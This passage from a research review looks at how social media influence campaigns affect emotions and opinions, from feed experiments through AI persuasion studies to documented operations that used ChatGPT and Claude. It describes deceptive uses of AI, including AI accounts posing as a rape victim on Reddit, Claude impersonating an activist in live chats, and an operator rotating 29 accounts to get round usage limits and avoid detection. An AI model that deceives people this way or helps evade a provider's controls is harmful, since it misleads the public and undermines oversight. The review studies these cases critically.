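The same study tested whether Russian holidays changed the Hedonometer, a daily index of the mood of English-language tweets. Each word has a happiness score from 1 to 9, and the daily average usually lies between 5 and 7. The researchers found no detectable change on Russian holidays, and they could rule out effects of around 0.01. By comparison, the index rises by 0.056 on American holidays. It fell by 0.06 when the Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court and by 0.2 on the day of a mass shooting in Dayton, Ohio.

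The IRA's tweets fell by only about a third on a holiday. If mood responds in proportion, the upper limit on the whole operation's effect is nearer 0.03, which is still less than the lift from an American holiday. So the IRA probably did not make English-speaking Twitter as a whole much gloomier.

But an average over all of Twitter can hide a large effect on a few users. If people exposed to the IRA wrote 1% of English tweets, a full-point change in their average would move the index by only 0.01. A full point is five times the drop on the day of the Dayton shooting. Since a few people received most of the IRA's posts, an effect on a small group is quite possible, and the Hedonometer would probably miss it.

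### Removing emotional posts on Facebook

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide who sees what. In the best-known one on emotion, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012 (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). Facebook left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. The share ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. The control groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random.

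When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. When people saw fewer negative posts, the changes went in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 SD. Each person wrote about 200 words that week on average, so the 0.1-point fall means roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

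Users had agreed to take part only by accepting Facebook's terms. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that this may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

The experiment shows that other people's posts can change the emotions users express, but not that anyone felt differently. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may write fewer of her own because she has less good news to respond to. Kramer and colleagues reply that simple mimicry cannot explain why removing negative posts made people's own posts more positive, but they did not ask users how they felt.

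An effect this small would be very hard to detect in the data most studies of coordinated accounts use. Detecting 0.02 SD with 80% power takes about 39,000 people in each group, even with random assignment. The Gaza study had 1,766 users who had contact with coordinated accounts. If such contact has an effect of similar size, a clear result in a study that small is more likely to come from selection or the news than from the contact itself.

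### Moving partisan hostility up and down on X

Researchers usually need a platform's help to run experiments on exposure and rarely get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A browser extension can let them run one without that help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to change the order of posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail.

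The extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About one in ten posts in participants' feeds met this definition before the experiment.

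The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days, then ran two experiments in parallel over the next seven, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it added an average of 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, matched to the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

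People answered short questions in their feed about how they felt at that moment. They answered the question about the other party again in a survey after the experiment. All outcomes in the table use a scale from 0 to 100, and each figure is the difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
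| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

This experiment is the best evidence so far that political posts on X can change the emotions people feel. The researchers asked participants directly how they felt, so the result does not depend on using a classifier to infer emotions from their tweets. Random assignment rules out the explanation that angrier people sought out angrier posts. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

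The lasting effects are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in warmth after the experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiment and suggest that the changes were short-lived. But in the final survey, people reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, on a five-point scale. Someone whose anger had risen by five points out of 100 for a few moments a day might well give the same answer as before.

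If hostile posts affect emotion only briefly, a study that averages users' tweets over a week should find less change than one that looks at the following day. The Gaza study found more significant changes over longer periods, but those periods also contained more tweets and more of the war.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to either the feed that X's algorithm selects or the chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). The researchers paid users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, but did not choose which posts to promote. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

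Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made political opinions 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views about current events. For instance, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching had no significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being.

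That null result does not contradict the reranking experiment, in which Piccardi and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility users saw. The algorithm showed users somewhat more conservative content and much less from news organisations, but it was not designed to change their exposure to partisan hostility. Earlier experiments with Meta made broad changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds, such as restoring chronological order, and also found no effect on polarisation.

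Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed ended up with almost the same opinions as those who stayed on the algorithmic one. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. However, users had chosen their original feeds before the experiment, so those who started on the algorithmic feed may also have differed from those who started on the chronological one in how easily new content influenced them.

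This asymmetry matters for the surveys of people exposed to the IRA. The agency began its English-language work around 2014, roughly two years before the first of the two Twitter panels. If early contact had changed people's opinions and later contact only maintained that change, the panels would have found no change between surveys. For the same reason, a study that used a ban on AI accounts as a natural experiment might find that removing them had no effect, even if their arrival had changed opinions.

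### Larger and longer feed experiments

Effects on affective polarisation remain small when experiments last longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new ranking systems. One system moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down, and another added articles from a range of news organisations.

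Taken together, the five systems reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The researchers compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so their feelings about the other party changed by less than 1.5 degrees.

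The estimate of the effect after several months is based on far fewer than 9,386 people, because only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out depended on which feed people had. They also found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence.

A smaller experiment, with 664 participants, suggests that toxic posts may affect momentary anger and longer-term well-being in opposite ways. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks from randomly chosen users of the same three platforms. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD among users whose feeds were less toxic. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

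The researchers attribute this to people losing contact with their social circle along with the insults. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Coordinated accounts are usually strangers, so hiding their posts might not cause the same harm. The confidence interval for the main effect is also wide, from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Still, a campaign's posts could make people angry when they read them without making them feel worse a month later.

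### From hostile posts to coordinated campaigns

Feed experiments show that what people see can change their emotions and their feelings about the other party, mostly by small amounts. None randomised exposure to a coordinated campaign. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added were already circulating on X, and the researchers did not separate posts by coordinated accounts from other posts.

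A campaign might have more influence than the same number of unrelated posts, because its accounts can repeat a claim until it seems widely believed, or reply to one person again and again. Experiments that move individual posts up a feed do not reproduce either tactic.

A campaign might also have less influence, because every post in a feed takes the place of another. If an IRA tweet insulting Democrats pushed a real Republican's insult further down, the reader saw the same amount of hostility as she would have otherwise. Her feelings would probably have changed little, even if hostile posts generally make people dislike the other party. To estimate what a campaign adds, researchers would need to know what people would have seen without it.

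The amount of exposure matters too. The experiment on X added about 11 hostile posts a day, roughly as many as the IRA put in most people's feeds over eight months in 2016. For the most exposed 1%, the IRA supplied far more than the experiment did.

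## Experiments on AI-written persuasion

The feed experiments rearranged posts that were already circulating, whoever had written them. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to read text written by a language model or to chat with one. Random assignment prevents selection bias, but most of these experiments measure agreement with a claim, and nearly all of them pay participants to attend to the material.

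### Articles and conversations

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six English-language propaganda articles with versions written by GPT-3, an early language model. Journalists and researchers had traced the originals to covert campaigns aligned with Iran or Russia. The study measured whether more than 8,000 American adults agreed with the propaganda's main claims. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and at least as persuasive on average when a person edited the instructions and selected the better articles. A campaign could therefore save money on writers, but it would still need to get people to read the articles.

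Later experiments mostly use conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. On average, their agreement rose 9.4 points more than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

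Some participants read a 200-word message instead. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The GPT-4.5 figures imply a similar effect. For a campaign on X, the 7-point estimate is more relevant than the 9.4-point one, because few users will spend nine minutes arguing with a stranger, but 200 words is still several times the length of an ordinary post.

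In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert campaign would hide this.

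### What made the models more persuasive

Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It shifted people's views by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Many of these factual claims were wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

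Extra training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies and picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This added 2.32 points on average to the effect of two openly available models. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. With the scoring method, the smaller of the two open models went from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore probably do without the largest commercial models and the safeguards their developers impose.

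Personalisation added little, raising persuasion by 0.43 points on average and by no more than 1 point with any method. The researchers gave some models a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested GPT-4 in conversations with and without personal data, and other researchers cited their experiment as evidence that personalisation works. The larger study suggests that it does, but only slightly. Both studies tested whether adapting an argument to the listener makes it more persuasive, but personal data might be more useful for deciding whom to approach.

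Newer models have been more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people chatted with a human or with one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. Compared with a non-political chat, the models moved attitudes by about 13.9 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary crowd workers by 4.7.

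The models' advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then scored a little under 10 points, no better than debaters given extra coaching.

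Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles short posts, since 50 words is about the length of a post on X. It suggests that a model replying in a thread would lose much of its advantage over a skilled human, though it would still cost far less. But participants read about six messages in a row, all written in reply to them, so the 10-point result is not a reliable estimate of the effect of a single post.

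### Emotion and action

None of the results so far concerns affective polarisation. A person can shift towards a candidate without changing how they feel about the other party's voters.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions when AI models urged them to. The two experiments included 14,779 British adults, and the petitions covered subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. Compared with a neutral chat, the models' urging raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

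The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions and the worst of eight for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An operation that wants a protest or a pile-on may therefore gain more from finding sympathisers than from converting opponents.

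This study also came closest to measuring emotion. In the second experiment, one set of instructions told the model to arouse people's emotions. Participants later rated from 0 to 100 how strongly their emotions had been aroused, along with other reactions such as anticipated regret. The instructions broadly produced the intended reactions. But the ratings were a check on whether the instructions worked, and they don't show whether a model can make people angry at their political opponents or how long the anger would last.

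In the contest with human experts, people also rated AI fundraisers higher than professional canvassers on emotional activation. They rated the AI higher on all six other mechanisms. The researchers think these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

The best evidence on anger comes from experiments that reordered existing posts on X, while the best evidence on AI comes from experiments that measured agreement. Combining the two takes some guesswork. AI changed the most minds when it was instructed to give facts, and a campaign that wanted to provoke anger would presumably instruct it differently.

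### Several AI accounts that agree

A campaign can also have many accounts say the same thing. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes the arguments more persuasive. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were identical in all three conditions, and groups of three or five agents took turns presenting them.

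Three agents that disagreed with a participant shifted the participant's view 0.51 points towards theirs on a six-point scale, while a single agent shifted it 0.16 points away. Five agents did not produce a larger shift than three. Participants also felt more pressure to agree with a group, even though they knew its members were AI.

With about 31 people in each condition, this experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least 0.7 SD. The observed difference was about 0.73 SD. When an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, results just above that threshold tend to be overestimates. Only three of the eight overall comparisons were significant, and there was no difference in opinion change on one of the two topics. The experiment gives some reason to think that apparent agreement matters, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate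 of how much.

Song and colleagues also report that five agreeing agents made people more "polarised" than three did. They use "polarised" to mean that participants who already shared the agents' view moved further from the midpoint of the scale, which is not a measure of emotion or affective polarisation.

The operator of a network could also have two of its accounts on X argue in public until one gives in. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar setup, in which one AI agent tries to persuade a participant while a second agent listens. In some conditions the second agent visibly comes to agree, and in another it stays uncommitted. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of seeing someone persuaded from the effect of having a second agent present.

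People may discount agreement between AI agents. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether AI agents create pressure to conform. It cites one study suggesting that people treat agents as search tools, and so see several that agree as no more reliable than one. Discounting their agreement is sensible if the agents all run on the same model, but it would protect users less on a platform where AI accounts pass as people.

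*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) mixed people and AI agents in different proportions and had them agree on a shared description. Participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they judged to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. The task was about wording rather than politics, but the result raises the possibility that suspicion protects people least where a campaign's AI accounts make up the largest share of participants.

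Experiments with simulated social networks resemble a real platform more closely. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants could choose whom to follow, including a bot that argued for accurate beliefs. About 70% followed the bot at least once. They also tended to follow people whose views were close to the bot's, so the bot influenced which other opinions they saw. A study that counts only direct contact with an AI account would miss this indirect influence.

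Afterwards, 51% of those in the bot's network reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of the control group. Many people therefore noticed the bot, but a fair number also suspected accounts that were not bots. Beliefs still moved towards the bot's position. Since that position was correct, the result may not apply to a bot that spreads falsehoods.

Getting people to use an artificial platform is hard. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reuses data from an experiment in which bots ran influence campaigns on a purpose-built site. Of 225 recruits, 86 actively took part, only 32 of them daily. About 84% of the recruits were men and 97% had a university degree.

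Low participation makes effects much harder to detect. Suppose bots change the views of active users by 0.1 SD and affect nobody else. If everyone is active, a researcher needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 38% are active, as here, the average effect falls to 0.038 SD and she needs about 10,700 per group. She could analyse only the active users, but people who keep using a site full of bots may differ from those who keep using one without them.

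### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview instead of using paid participants. On this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody deleted.

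| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers describe the AI as three to six times as persuasive as humans. But they randomised only which kind of AI reply a post received, so the comparison with humans is observational. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, and many probably write only a line or two, whereas each AI reply was picked as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users, and the personalised replies outperformed 98% of the forum's experts. This makes the result harder to dismiss, although that comparison wasn't randomised either.

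The comparison between kinds of reply is a proper experiment. Personalisation made almost no difference, as in the survey experiments, but there were too few posts to rule out a gain of several percentage points.

A delta is a poster's public statement that a comment changed her view. It doesn't record how far the view moved, whether the change lasted or how she felt. People who post on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments and read the replies closely, unlike someone scrolling through X. The experiment also didn't vary how many accounts agreed with one another.

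The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Nobody on the forum had consented to it, and the accounts broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, feared that members could no longer trust they were arguing with people.

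The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university at first defended the project, saying that it yielded important insights with minimal risk, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team eventually apologised and promised not to publish the results or use the data again.

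The researchers did not ask for consent because the experiment depended on secrecy, but they did not need to have their accounts pose as rape victims to keep it secret. They could have tested the same arguments without invented biographies.

### From paid attention to ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Participants had consented to the study and knew they might encounter persuasive material.

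After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation in which a model openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21.

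Part of the gap is due to lack of contact. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned at all. Being in that group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so if each of those conversations had been as effective as the open one, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so the covert conversations were much weaker as well as rarer. They contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

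Timing may also explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as causal, because those people may differ from the rest, but the result is consistent with effects that fade.

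They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a survey guarantees that a persuasive conversation happens, whereas people outside one rarely start a conversation about politics. The same objection applies to campaigns on X, except that an account can post whatever it likes and reply to strangers, while a chatbot has to wait for a chance to bring up politics. The account still has to get people's attention. The covert chatbot's users were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Being obvious is less of a risk for fake accounts than for a company that cares about losing customers, because someone running a thousand of them can replace the ones that people stop trusting.

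Others could argue that the experiments understate what a campaign can do. Most test a single contact with an unfamiliar AI. A campaign could keep a persona going for months, surround someone with accounts that seem to agree, and do this to millions of people at little cost. Whether the effects would add up depends partly on how quickly they fade.

| Experiment | Time since contact | Share of the effect left |
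|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, separate test of a chatbot that praised social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

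Suppose that a campaign moves someone by e points every day, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one day to the next. The total then levels off at

e ÷ (1 − r)

If 40% of an effect survives for a month and it fades at a steady rate, the share that survives each day, r, is about 0.97. The effect of a campaign that moved someone by 0.1 points a day would level off at about 3.3 points. A single conversation that moved the same person by 10 points would leave 4 after one month and less than 1 after three. On these assumptions, weak but constant contact has the larger lasting effect.

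The calculation assumes that the hundredth post moves people as much as the first, but later posts may have less effect if people get bored, start to notice the campaign or hear the other side. Velez and colleagues found that the effect did not clearly grow from week to week, and that people whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others. But even the third of the group with the most predicted opportunities averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, too few to show what dozens of posts a day would do. The users most exposed to the IRA in 2016 had even more than that in their feeds.

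## Documented campaigns that used AI

Real campaigns have to find their own readers, unlike persuasion experiments, in which researchers pay people to read AI-written text. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns concerns the content their operators produced. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

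### A botnet that gave itself away

ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock message containing the words "as an AI language model", and careless operators sometimes let their bots post the refusal. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts that they called "fox8" after one of the sites.

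ChatGPT appears to have written tweets for a network of Twitter bots that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The operators also used selfies stolen from other websites to disguise the bots. On average, each bot had 74 followers, about 14 of them other bots in the network. The bots were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same phrase, so some of their apparent engagement came from within the network.

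Yang and Menczer studied the bots, not their readers, so the case provides no evidence of an effect on anyone. The sample also includes only accounts that had posted the giveaway phrase by mistake. The search would have missed all 1,140 of them if their operators had used a simple filter for that phrase.

### A news site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site in *Generative propaganda* to study what changes when a propagandist starts using AI.

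Until September 2023, DC Weekly mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September it published rewritten articles instead, many based on Fox News stories. One rewritten article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with the model's notes on the slant it had given the story, for example that the text favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

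The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier, busier period. Output had dropped sharply in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have made AI's effect look even larger. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

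They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. This measures how mixed each article is, so a site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero despite covering every topic. The site also began drawing on mainstream outlets and Russian-language state media, which AI could translate and slant, and this is better evidence that its range broadened.

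Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.05).

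That rules out a large loss of credibility among these 20 articles, but it does not isolate the effect of AI, because the articles from the two periods also came from different sources. With only ten articles from each period, one unusually convincing article could also shift the result, and the standard errors account for differences between readers but not between articles.

AI seems to have let DC Weekly publish far more without making each article less persuasive. The site's total influence would have risen 2.4-fold only if readership had grown as fast as output, and the researchers did not measure readership. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look real. The stories that spread were ones the operation had made up, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that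 claim on social media.

### Nine campaigns that used Claude

A company that runs an AI model can see what operators ask the model to do, sometimes before they post anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The grades in the table show how far an operation spread, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Operator and target | What Claude did | How Anthropic found it | Grade |
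|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| French advertising agency, six continents | Wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Investigations into operations in the region | 2 |
| Turkish technology company, Malaysia | Built software to target voters and manage about 1,000 fake X accounts | Internal detection | 2 |
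| People working for Russian state media | Drafted articles, captions and voiceovers | Internal detection | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote manuals, personas and posts in several languages | Internal investigation | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news stories in fixed batches | Internal investigation | 3 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live chats, among other tasks | Internal investigation | 2 |
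| One person in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, target profiles and testimony for the UN | Internal investigation | 3 |

In most of these cases, people chose the message and used Claude as a writer, translator or programmer. The Kenyan operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, then asked for tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from the public. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

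The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision. A program named "fake_news_3.py" prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operator turned the results into videos, and another program scheduled them for YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get round usage limits and avoid detection.

The Iranian exiles' operation came closest to letting an AI hold relationships with real people. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist to learn his style, told it that it was now the activist, and used it in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was helping to write the replies. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

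There is much less evidence about the audience. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted them on X, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. One Telegram post that Claude wrote for a Russian state outlet got about 2,000 views. The Malaysian software reported views and likes in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. The software also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million to support the prime minister.

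### Two "false fronts" that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first high-impact ratings to two operations, which its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark" (Russian) and "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian). Neither was mainly a network of fake accounts posting AI-written text.

Dark Clark worked in Latin America through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. Its local employees wrote most of its published research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports gave OpenAI an unusually full view of the operation,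 including pay and hiring, but the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

There was also outside evidence that the operation's claims had spread. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim. In Ecuador, fact-checkers had already rebutted a video about recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, treats such responses as signs that a claim has become too big for the authorities to ignore.

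A denial shows that officials had heard the claim and thought it worth answering, but not how many Bolivians believed the recording or whether it made anyone angrier. People in La Paz were already protesting, so a rise in angry posts that week would be hard to attribute to the recording.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. ChatGPT polished the articles, prepared the pitches and wrote batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The follower count measures potential exposure at best, and the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The social media comments also got relatively few likes, views or replies.

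OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4, but said that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The high ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI-written posts influence people. Dark Clark's reach depended on unwitting employees and on schools that the operators tricked into holding events (Lautman, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, 2026). The Iranian articles reached readers because editors accepted them.

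### Suspected Chinese accounts and American data centres

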